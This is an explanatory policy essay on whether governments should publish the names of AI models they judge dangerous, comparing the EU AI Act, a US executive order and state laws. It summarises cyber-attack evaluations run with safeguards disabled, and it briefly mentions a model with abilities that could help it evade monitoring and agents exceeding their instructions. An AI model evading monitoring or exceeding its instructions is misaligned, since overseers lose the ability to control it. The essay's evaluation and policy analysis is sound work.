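# Should governments publicly name the AI models they judge most dangerous?

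## What does a government say when it calls an AI model dangerous?

Several governments now test advanced artificial intelligence models for abilities that could cause severe harm, and some attach legal consequences to the results. A designation is an official decision that a model falls into a category with special duties or treatment. Public naming is a separate step, in which the government publishes the name of a model it has judged dangerous, with or without its reasons. The European Union's AI Act requires a public list of the models in its category, while the United States relies on a classified test and has not published its framework. Whether governments should publish these names depends on what people would learn from them, which depends on how officials test a model and how much its developer has already disclosed.

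### Models, weights and access

An AI model of this kind is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question or computer code, into an output. Developers often connect it to tools so that it can run programs and work through long tasks by itself. Training sets the model weights, which are the billions of numbers inside the function. The weights are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model without paying to train it.

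The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and answers customers' requests on its own computers, so it can refuse a request, watch for suspicious patterns, ban an account or switch the service off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machines. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but a skilled user can remove those refusals by retraining it, and nobody can recall the downloaded files.

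### How testers look for a dangerous capability

A dangerous capability is one that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or nobody controlled it. The ability to attack computers is a convenient example because two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have described in some detail how they measure it. In July 2026 they jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests.

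One of them, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and records how far the model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which gives the attacker control of the target. The other test, "The Last Ones", is a cyber range, a simulated network that experts have built with weaknesses in it. It has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete the rest of the attack alone.

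To measure the most that each model could do, the testers switched off the safeguards on the American closed models. (Safeguards are the measures that limit harm from a model, including refusals, monitoring, access rules and protection of the weights.) When a model still refuses questions, its score is harder to interpret. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's public report on a model released that September, gives an example. GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent on 60 questions about hands-on knowledge relevant to biological weapons, below the 80 percent that OpenAI uses as a warning line. The model had refused many of the questions, and its score rose to 90 percent when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers.

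A test can understate or overstate a model's ability. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound, since better prompting or more time might draw out more ability. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, however, may be inflated, because some of these old flaws appeared in its training data. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different known flaw and broke in through that. The cyber range also overstates models' abilities, because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. An official who calls a model dangerous based on such tests is therefore relying on judgment as well as measurement.

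### Hazard and risk

The word "dangerous" can refer to hazard or risk. Hazard is the harm a model could do. Risk is how likely and how severe harm is, given the safeguards around the model and who can access it. The tests just described measure hazard, since they are run with safeguards off.

One set of weights can carry very different risks depending on its safeguards and who can use it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products with the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organizations must apply for Mythos. OpenAI reports a similar arrangement for Astra, which completed 2.4 percent of test requests to write a demonstration exploit under ordinary access and 92 percent under Daybreak Blue, a setting for vetted defenders. The hazard is the same in both cases, and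 a government that published only the name "Astra" would leave readers to guess which setting it meant.

Kimi K3 shows that the most capable model is not necessarily the riskiest. It was well behind the leading models on every measure that UK AISI and CAISI reported. It reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. It achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 browser flaws, while the leading models did so on 20 on average. But it completed the whole simulated attack in one attempt out of ten, and the two institutes concluded from this that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it a way in. Its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests, and Moonshot AI planned to release the weights within days.

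A criminal trying to break into a small firm would succeed more reliably with the stronger closed models, but their public versions have the safeguards that the testers disabled. Kimi K3 would be less reliable but would do little to block the attempt, so it may well be the riskier model for that target. The stronger models are probably riskier for a well-defended bank, since an attacker gains little from a model that cannot finish an exploit. Alongside the Kimi results, The Decoder, a technology news site, quoted UK AISI's warning that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A list of the most hazardous models could therefore differ from a list of the riskiest, and a government that publishes one of them has to make clear which it is.

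### Six facts a government can reveal

A government holds at least six kinds of fact about the models it has judged, and it can publish some and keep others secret, though discussions of secrecy tend to treat disclosure as all or nothing. The table gives an invented example of each kind.

| What the government reveals | What the announcement might contain |
|---|---|
| Criteria | Officials look at whether a model can attack computer networks without human help. |
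| Threshold | A model qualifies if it completes a simulated attack in at least half of its attempts. |
| Number | Three models qualify. |
| Names | One of them is Model X, from Company Y. |
| Reasons | Model X passed the test, and Company Y does not check who its customers are. |
| Test evidence | Scores, test conditions and a record of what Model X did at each step. |

The text of Executive Order 14409 in the Federal Register (2026) publicly names advanced cyber capabilities as the American criterion, but it leaves measuring them and setting the threshold to a classified process. The public can therefore learn which kind of ability counts, but not what level of it the government considers dangerous.

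A developer may also publish plenty of evidence but no clear threshold, which leaves readers unable to check its verdict. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 described an exercise in which expert teams used the model on hard biological problems. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, though no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its second biology threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but objected that nobody outside the company could tell what higher number would have changed it.

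Disclosing one fact can also reveal another. If a government publishes its criterion and the number of models that meet it, an informed reader might be able to guess the names, because only a few companies build frontier models and several of them publish their scores. If it publishes the names, a reader can infer something about the threshold by comparing the public scores of listed and unlisted models. The precision of these guesses would depend on how closely the secret test resembles the public ones.

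### Designating, reporting and warning

People use "naming" for three official acts that differ in what they do to the developer and in whom they address.

A legal designation changes what someone must or may do. Under the American order, the director of the National Security Agency determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Such a designation can have its full legal effect on a developer even if the public never hears of it. Governments can also act against particular models without any such category. According to Bike4Mind's documentation page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic suspended access to both models on June 12, 2026, after a US export-control directive, and posted a notice of the suspension in its launch announcement.

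A published test report describes what testers found and has no legal effect in itself. Examples include the Kimi K3 assessment and UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which covers a closed American model. CAISI (2026) also assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found its cyber abilities similar to those of an American model released about four months earlier. These reports all name a model in the title but don't put it in an official class of dangerous models, so they aren't public naming in the strict sense, though a newspaper reader might not see the difference.

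A public warning is for the people who might be harmed, and it should tell them what to do. Britain divides this work. UK AISI measures what models can do, then works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, which publish advice to businesses. These roles overlap somewhat. When UK AISI published test results for Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it also said in the same post that British organizations would need to deal with tangible risks in the coming months. This is close to a warning, but it is about the pace of progress across the field more than any one model, and a business could act on it without knowing any model's name.

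### What developers already publish

A government adds no new information by calling a model dangerous if the danger is already public knowledge. Large developers now publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities, tests and safeguards. The card for GPT-6 Astra shows how extensive this disclosure can be.

OpenAI says Astra is its first model to reach "Critical", the level at which its rules require the strongest cyber protections. Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. The supporting evidence includes an experiment in which OpenAI's staff gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, under a rule against offering hints. After 29 hours,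 Astra had a working attack on a test build that lacked some of the usual protections. After 12 more hours, it had adapted the attack to the official release.

The card also contains contrary evidence. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. UK AISI wrote a section reporting that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but made no claim about whether it would succeed. So some of what a government learns about a model reaches the public through the developer.

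In August, before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical for cybersecurity, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

An official announcement that Astra is dangerous would add the government's own judgment to what is already public, namely the model's name, the developer's rating and the general character of the tests. That judgment might matter a good deal where the evidence is mixed, as it is between OpenAI's browser experiment and Irregular's results. The government could also place rival companies on one scale. OpenAI's "Critical" and Anthropic's biology thresholds are set by the companies themselves and worded differently, and each company applies its own. If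 a developer has published no card for a model, or is still keeping the model to itself, an official announcement could make all of this public for the first time, including the model's existence.

### True information that does harm

The case for secrecy depends on the idea of an information hazard. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined this as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. A false entry on a list would therefore be a different kind of wrong. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is hazardous as data, but drawing attention to something can also increase the danger, even if it is already known.

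OpenAI applied the idea to its own card, naming the model and disclosing that it had crossed the line but withholding some of the details. It showed the detailed scenarios it uses to plan against biological attacks only to selected outsiders, citing information hazards. It also withheld the names of the products that Astra had broken into, since they might remain unpatched, and an internal report on safeguards, which could help attackers. So at least one developer with strong commercial reasons to care about theft and reputation judged that a name and a rating were safe to publish, but that much of the detail behind them was not.

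A government might reasonably judge otherwise, because its word carries a different authority, it may know things the developer does not, and it can name models whose makers would rather stay silent. Whether governments should publish the names of the models they judge most dangerous depends on what official naming would add to public knowledge, what people could do with that information, and what harm it could help someone cause.

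## What do the European Union and the United States designate, and what do they publish?

The European Union decides which AI models belong in its advanced category mainly by comparing the computation used to train them with a figure in a published law. American officials test how well a model can attack computers, and they have no duty to tell the public which models qualify. EU law requires a list of models, but it does not yet appear on the European Commission's own pages, so readers will find no official names from either the EU or the United States.

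### How a model enters the EU category

The EU category, "model with systemic risk", covers only general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies can build into their products. As a rough guide, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can produce language, images or video. (FLOP are floating-point operations, the individual sums that a computer performs during training. Their total is the training compute.)

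The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two ways a general-purpose AI model can be classified as posing systemic risk. First, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Officials can assess these with benchmarks and other technical tools, but they don't have to if the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, because the Act then presumes that it has them. Second, the Commission can decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, even if it is below that threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria in an annex to the Act that include how autonomously the model works and what tools it can use.

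Developers can calculate in advance whether a model will cross the 10^25 FLOP line. For the usual kind of language model, training compute is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the line, while 20 trillion tokens would bring the total to 1.2 × 10^25. Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware they use. If 10,000 chips each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they would reach 10^25 in 29 days.

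The Commission accepts either kind of estimate. It also counts the compute developers use to generate synthetic training data toward the total, unless the data are publicly accessible. Developers often generate these data with another model, but the compute used to train that model does not count.

### From notification to reassessment

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of when its model meets the condition, or when it becomes known that it will. Companies have to reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate how much they will use before they start a large pre-training run, the long first stage of training. Officials may therefore learn of a model months before the public does. Developers send the notification through a platform called EU SEND, which keeps the information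 confidential, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

In the notification, the developer may argue that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. It could show, for instance, that the model's abilities fall short of those of the most advanced models. The burden of proof is on the developer. Good safeguards are generally not enough, because the developer has to show that the model would pose no systemic risk even without them.

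The special duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold, so they continue while the developer and the European Commission argue. The Commission explains in its questions and answers on the guidelines that the duties end when it informs the developer that it accepts the arguments. If it rejects them, the model stays in the category.

If a developer fails to notify the Commission of a model but the Commission learns of it in some other way, the Commission can still designate it.

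If the Commission designates a model on the basis of the annex, the developer can request a reassessment after six months, but must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 gives this right only for designations based on the annex. For a model that entered the category through its training compute, the Commission says its ruling on a rebuttal may set conditions for reassessing the model.

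Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with adversarial tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, its powers range from requests for information to fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover and the recall of a model.

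### What a name on the EU list would mean

Under these rules, a model can join the EU category without any official judging it dangerous. A model above 10^25 FLOP enters automatically, and unless its developer objects, the Commission never has to decide whether the presumption was right. The Commission designates a model in the strict sense, by making a decision about that particular model, only when it uses the annex or finds a model that nobody had notified it about. It also describes models whose developers have adequate safeguards as still presenting "(acceptable) systemic risk", so a model could be on the list while the officials who maintain the list think its developer has the risk under control.

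The EU category is closer to a crude measure of hazard than to a measure of risk. If Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra were both trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and are both on the EU market, the EU list would include both. A reader could not learn from the names alone that Kimi K3's safeguards had failed to prevent attempted attacks in testing, or that Astra refuses most exploit requests from ordinary users.

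The names might not match the ones customers know. The Commission counts every version a developer derives from the same large pre-training run as one model, whatever the developer calls it. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, would presumably be one entry. The Commission adopted this rule because developers constantly alter models after release and it found no good way to separate a modified model from a new one. It acknowledges that outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell whether a release counts as a new model.

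Under the Commission's test, a company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, this means a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

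The EU AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for the authorities, unless the model has systemic risk. Releasing a model's weights free of charge can count as placing it on the EU market. An EU list could therefore include open-weight models that nobody can withdraw, as well as closed models that their developers could switch off.

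The Act is harder to apply to a model that is still inside the company, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, argues that the Act's duties therefore may not clearly apply to a powerful model that its developer is only testing. The Commission does treat internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others in the EU, or affects people's rights there. It also expects developers to notify it before training has finished. Even so, a list of models on the market could easily omit the most capable model in existence.

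### The duty to publish, and the missing list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in this category and keep it current. The paragraph sets no deadline for the first list. It also doesn't specify what an entry must contain, so the Commission could comply by publishing only the models' names, without explaining how each one qualified.

The duty to publish is subject to the protection of intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. This protection can hardly cover the name of a model that its developer advertises, but it could cover the name or existence of a model still in training. It might also cover how versions are grouped. If the Commission listed two products as one model, competitors would learn that both came from the same pre-training run, which the developer may have kept secret. The drafters seem to have expected more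 objections from companies than from intelligence services, since this paragraph of the Act has no exception for security, though the Act has general rules on confidentiality elsewhere.

The Commission's pages on Article 52, its guidelines, its enforcement powers and frequently asked questions contain no list and give no date for one. None of them states that no list exists, so the Commission may have published one elsewhere, but its recent conduct makes this unlikely. At a press briefing on September 11, 2026, a Commission spokesperson told AI companies to get their advanced models under control and mentioned the power to recall them. But the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), which cites the German technology site heise.

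The Commission seems to know which models are in the systemic-risk category. Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their special duties. To address those questions, the AI Office needed at least a working list of who has such models. Huxiu reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and that the Commission did not publish all their names.

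The Commission has published other lists, which name organizations that signed voluntary codes. In August 2025 it named the companies that had signed its code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025) by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. In July 2026 it named more than 180 signatories to a code on labelling AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Neither list identifies any model with systemic risk, and a company can sign the general-purpose code without having one.

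### A threshold that may catch too many models

The Commission has given no public reason for the missing list, but the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which dates from 2023, is an obvious difficulty. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

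The Commission has also put off work on the other route into the category. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an internal document from early 2026 gave low priority to the rules on criteria for designating a model. More precise criteria would matter most for dangerous models trained with too little compute to reach the 10^25 threshold.

Readers would learn less from a longer list. If the list held five models, they could infer that each was among the largest in the world, but if it held 50, they could infer little more than that a well-funded company had recently trained each one. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would shorten the list but release developers of models between the current threshold and the new one from the special duties, unless the Commission designated those models individually. The Commission could instead keep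 the legal category broad and mark a smaller group within it, although Article 52 does not require this.

Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* lists the advantages of compute as a trigger: officials can measure it, developers know it before training starts, and using a lot of it requires expensive hardware. The same article calls it "a screen, not a definition of risk". More efficient methods let developers get the same abilities from less compute, and changes that need little compute can add abilities after the main training run without pushing a model over the threshold. Developers could exploit this to avoid the trigger. The article also treats secret capability tests as a screen. Officials should treat either trigger as a reason to look closely at a model, including whether its weights are open, how many people use it and what incidents it has caused.

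### The American order, step by step

The American system starts with a capability test. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order gives the decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and others.

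The wording leaves some doubt about what the director decides. The sentence about "such a determination" comes directly after the clause on the threshold, so it could refer to the threshold, the status of each model, or both. Both is the most natural reading, since someone has to apply the threshold once it exists.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The public release may come later still. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a LessWrong post, quotes a commentator who compared the order with a leaked earlier draft and said the main change was to shorten this review from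 90 days.

The category has a defensive purpose. Another part of the order directs officials to help organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The designation therefore helps determine which models defenders should receive early. Sharing the models also means their names cannot stay entirely within government, because a hospital has to know which model it is using, even if it isn't told that the model is officially "covered".

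The order covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The EU category is much wider because systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. An American list, if one existed, would be easier to interpret than the EU's because every model on it would have passed a test of cyber capability, but it would not show which models are dangerous in other ways.

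The order neither requires nor prohibits publishing a designation. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". When a developer gives the government access, confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements apply, which may protect the developer as much as the government. The order doesn't forbid a developer to announce that its own model is covered, though the framework or a private agreement might.

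The order also bars officials from reading it as authority to require a licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Just Security, a legal analysis site, argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute. The order gives developers no procedure for contesting an NSA designation, whereas the EU allows a rebuttal and a six-month reassessment. A closing clause states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government.

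### The framework that nobody has published

The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was complete, but declined to disclose its contents or who had seen it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. The argument for hiding a test, that developers could prepare for it or attackers could learn from it, applies much less to a document about who sends what to whom and when. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so the main companies under the system knew its outline while the public did not.

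Officials have disclosed just as little about who takes part. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not name the companies in the programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and critics had by then sued federal agencies over it (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reported on October 13 that it was still not public. The open questions included which models it covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

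### What the developers disclosed

Most of what the public knows about how the American system works in practice comes from the companies. On June 26, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and said that, at the government's request, it was starting with "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners", whose names it had given the government. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes this statement and a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the announcement as confirming earlier leaks to the media. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

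Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had imposed the export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes them as a federal ban on foreigners using Fable 5, while the Center for American Progress stresses that they removed the models from public access altogether. Both could be right if Anthropic could not quickly distinguish American users from foreign ones.

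In both cases the public learned that the government had acted against a particular model, and roughly what it had done. The public did not learn whether the model was a covered frontier model. OpenAI's statement doesn't use the term, and both episodes happened before the White House had finished the framework. Neither episode revealed a test result or a threshold. The government's actions don't show that either company's model would have qualified, because an official could have worried about something else, such as safeguards that were easy to get around.

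The Center for American Progress argues that these interventions have made the framework voluntary in name only, because companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center, a committed critic of the administration, cannot show what OpenAI would have done if the government had left Anthropic alone. But OpenAI has itself said that it delayed a general release at the government's request. If developers treat such requests as orders, a covered designation affects customers and competitors in practice, whatever the order provides about licences.

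### Does the order exclude open-weight models?

The order's text does not exclude open-weight models, though some accounts claim that it does. The benchmarking process applies to "AI models" without qualification, and the order mentions publication or distribution only in the clause that rules out mandatory licences.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview it gave to big companies. The claim that the framework does not cover open-source models may have started as a misunderstanding of that fact. This is a guess, since none of these accounts establishes where the claim began. The finished framework could also contain an exclusion that the order lacks, and outsiders cannot check until somebody publishes it.

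In practice the system fits open-weight models badly, because it relies on early access and gradual release to trusted partners, while a developer that publishes its weights gives them to everyone at once. A Chinese company is also unlikely to volunteer its next model to the NSA. The government can still test an open-weight model after release without the developer's help, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and the order would allow the director to designate it. By then it would be too late to arrange early access, so the designation would mainly provide information, and only to the people told about it.

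### California and New York leave publication to developers

Two American states have taken a third approach, in which the developer does most of the publishing. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU figure. Later retraining counts toward the total, and the main disclosure duties begin when the developer deploys the model, as Huxiu also notes. The developer must then publish a transparency report on the model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and publish a general safety framework. They report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is to publish only anonymized summaries.

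New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, similarly requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to issue annual reports.

Neither law has officials decide which models are dangerous and publish their names. A patient reader could compile a list of the models above California's threshold from the developers' reports, which would contain more information about each model than the EU's list has to. The list would lack independent judgment because each company assesses its own model. It would also omit unreleased models that companies use internally.

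The table sets these regimes against the six kinds of fact that a government can reveal.

| Fact | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14409 | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Public: capabilities or impact on a par with the most advanced models | Public in outline: advanced cyber capabilities | Public, in the statutes |
| Threshold | Public: 10^25 FLOP, with room for the Commission to add models below it | Classified | Public: 10^26 FLOP in California |
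| Number | Would follow from the list | Not published | No official count of models |
| Names | The law requires a list, but none is visible on the Commission's pages | Not published; developers have disclosed some government interventions | Developers name their own models when they release them |
| Reasons | Article 52(6) does not require them | Not published | Large developers summarize their own risk assessments |
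| Test evidence | Goes to the AI Office in confidence | Shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Developers publish summaries |

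## What does the public gain from knowing the names?

If governments published the names of the models they judge dangerous, buyers could choose other models and network defenders could prepare for attacks. Voters and legislators could judge how well officials were doing their jobs, and developers might improve their safeguards to avoid embarrassment. Some of these benefits depend on the name more than others. A company that relies on one model needs to know whether officials are worried about that model, whereas a senator who suspects that the rules are unfair mainly needs to see the rules. Nobody has measured the effects of an official list of dangerous AI models, since none seems to exist yet, but economists have studied the effects of governments publishing comparable facts about restaurants, water utilities and workplaces.

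### Would buyers choose differently?

Buyers can avoid a dangerous product only if they know its name. If they cannot tell a careful seller from a careless one, the careful seller earns nothing for the extra expense. An inspector's label lets buyers see the difference and choose the careful seller, which gives every seller a reason to be more careful.

Los Angeles County provided the best-known test of this idea in 1998, when it began to require restaurants to post hygiene grades in their windows. Inspectors already scored restaurants out of 100, but few diners saw the scores. Now a score of 90 or more earned an A, a score in the 80s a B and a score in the 70s a C. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) studied the cards' effects by using differences in when cities within the county adopted them. It found that inspection scores rose and that revenue became more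 closely tied to hygiene. Revenue rose by roughly 6 percent at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1 percent at those with a C. The paper also compared hospital admissions for food-borne illness with those in the rest of California, and estimated that the cards had reduced them by 20 percent.

The hospital estimate was important because higher scores might only mean that inspectors had become more generous, especially to restaurants just short of an A. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) undermined that estimate in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. Using better data, they found that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades were introduced. Admissions would have fallen afterwards anyway, and they fell just as much in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. This criticism does not affect the finding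 about revenue, so there is still decent evidence that diners respond to a grade, but much weaker evidence that their response makes anyone healthier.

The diners' response also depended on conditions that mostly don't hold for AI models. A diner sees one letter on the door when choosing where to eat, and there is usually another restaurant nearby. Most importantly, the diner who ignores a C is the one who may get ill, whereas a model that is dangerous because it can break into computers harms whoever the attacker chooses. An accounting firm that uses such a model to check invoices would be no safer with a weaker one, and might prefer the stronger one, since models that are good at finding flaws in software also tend to be good at writing it. Unlike a poor hygiene grade, a designation for cyber capability would identify something many buyers are paying for, and might attract some of them.

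A buyer who did care about the label would have trouble applying it. GPT-6 Astra refuses most exploit requests from ordinary users but fulfils most of them for vetted defenders, so naming the model alone would overstate the danger of the product most customers use. A company also could not learn from a cyber designation whether the model tends to exceed its instructions when it works as an agent, which is the danger the company itself would face.

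A better reason for buyers to want the names is that the government might cut off their supply. *Complaint* (2026), filed by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns and litigates against authoritarian government, states that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with the June directive that took Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline. Tech Policy Press reports that the shutdown lasted nineteen days and that customers discovered without warning that officials could switch off a critical supplier. A bank that knew officials had designated its main model could have kept a second one ready, even if it wasn't worried about hacking. But designation would be an imperfect guide to shutdowns, because the Commerce Department acted under export-control law, not the order that created the covered category.

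### Pressure on developers

Disclosure can change what a supplier does even if its customers cannot leave. Most households, for example, can get tap water from only one supplier. In 1996 Congress required utilities to report their water quality and any violations to their customers each year, and utilities serving more than 10,000 people had to mail the report to every household. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, followed 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and compared the systems that had to mail reports with smaller ones that did not. They estimated that the mailing requirement reduced total violations by 30 to 44 percent and the more severe health violations by 40 to 57 percent. Utilities collect many of their own samples, so some of the reduction could come from changes in how they tested.

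The pressure on suppliers presumably came from complaints, local politics and managers' reluctance to send bad news to every home in town. Each household received a report about its own supplier that listed the level of each contaminant beside the legal limit. This helped because customers could see whom to blame and managers could see what to fix, which a statewide total would not have shown.

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied something closer to public naming. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers it had fined heavily. Its regional offices generally issued one if the proposed penalty reached a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Employers just above the cutoff had probably behaved about as badly as those just below it, so Johnson could attribute later differences between them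 to the publicity.

The press releases mainly affected neighbouring workplaces. After a press release, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The evidence suggested that employers were trying to keep their own workers from organizing, complaining or leaving.

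Some of these conditions hold unusually well for AI. Only a few companies build frontier models, each watches the others closely, and all of them compete for a small number of skilled researchers who could object or resign. If naming one developer frightened the rest into tightening their safeguards, that could benefit the public much more than any change at the named company.

But OSHA named employers for breaking rules, and they could respond by complying. A developer named for its model's capability would have spent a great deal of money to produce that capability. It could get off the list only by making the model less capable or making it appear less capable in the test. Neither the EU category nor the American one rewards better safeguards, so a list based on either would put little pressure on developers to make the improvements the public most wants.

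A government that wanted this benefit would have to name models for weak safeguards and give the reason. Suppose UK AISI and CAISI had put Kimi K3 on an official list because its safeguards failed to prevent attempted attacks. Moonshot AI would have known what to fix in its next model, and other developers would have known what to avoid, although nobody could have repaired the copies that people had already downloaded. It is hard to say how strongly the companies would react. Customers learned something new from the Massachusetts reports, whereas several AI developers already publish much of what an official label would reveal.

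### What a named test report gives defenders

A defender is anyone who has to keep a network safe, from a national security agency to the only technician at a small firm. A warning helps defenders if it changes what they do before an attack, such as which flaws they repair first or how quickly they install updates.

UK AISI's April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview shows what a good warning contains. Anthropic had given the model only to selected organizations, so most defenders could not test it. In three of ten attempts, the model completed the whole attack on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had a way in, but could not say whether it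 would succeed against a well-defended target. It also advised organizations to get the basics right, including installing security updates promptly, strictly controlling access, and logging suspicious activity.

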